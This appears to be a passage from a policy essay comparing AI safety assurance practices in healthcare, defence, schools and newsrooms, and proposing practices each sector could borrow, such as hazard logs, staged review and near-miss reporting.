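Of the four sectors, healthcare comes closest to assuring the safety of the whole team, because the NHS gives the deploying organisation a duty separate from the manufacturer's. The manufacturer can test the warning tool, but the hospital has to consider its own wards. The arrangement fails if the hospital copies the manufacturer's safety case, which does not cover how many nurses work there at night. The European duties on high-risk AI would add to these demands, but those duties have been delayed by the amendments of July 2026.

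Defence has the most explicit tradition of testing crews with their equipment, and US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 also calls for realistic tests. Schools and newsrooms mostly buy or build AI tools much as they would other software, and learn about failures from complaints.

### What the sectors could borrow from one another

Hospitals could borrow the military drill in which the system gives wrong outputs. They would have to run it as a simulation with past patients' cases, much as Morey and colleagues did, because they could not deliberately mislead nurses about patients on a working ward. Hospitals could also publish the errors that a tool had contributed to, as newspapers publish corrections. This would warn other hospitals that use the tool, though privacy would limit the detail more than it usually does for a newspaper.

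Armed forces could adopt staged release for desk work. If an AI summarises intelligence reports, analysts could check every summary at first and then only a sample, returning to full review if errors exceed a set threshold. This would not work for a weapon that seldom fires. After 12 engagements without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is still about 22%, and an enemy may change tactics before the next one. For weapons, most of the evidence will have to come from exercises with realistic deception.

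A school could copy the hospital's hazard log at little expense. An entry might record that the marking software scores unusual essays too low, who is responsible for checking them, and what the checks found. Schools could also have a second teacher mark a random sample of essays without seeing the AI's marks. Joint testing on the scale of the nurse experiment is far beyond one school's budget, but an exam board or a government department could run it once for many schools. Each school would then only need to check whether its pupils and the time its teachers have for marking resemble those in the test.

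Newsrooms would gain most from reporting near misses. When an editor catches a false quotation just before publication, the error usually goes unrecorded. If editors logged these errors, a newspaper could see which tools produce them and how many it catches. It could then estimate how many it misses by checking a random sample of published articles against their sources. Suppose editors catch 30 false quotations in a month, and a check of one in ten published articles finds two more. About 20 probably reached readers, so the editors caught roughly 60%.

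Unlike other healthcare safety practices, official approval of tools should not be extended to newsrooms. A government that could withhold approval could use that power to pressure the press. Approval is also less necessary in journalism, because most errors in an article can be corrected. Publishers could instead let an outside body audit their checks and publish the results, and editors would still decide which tools to use.
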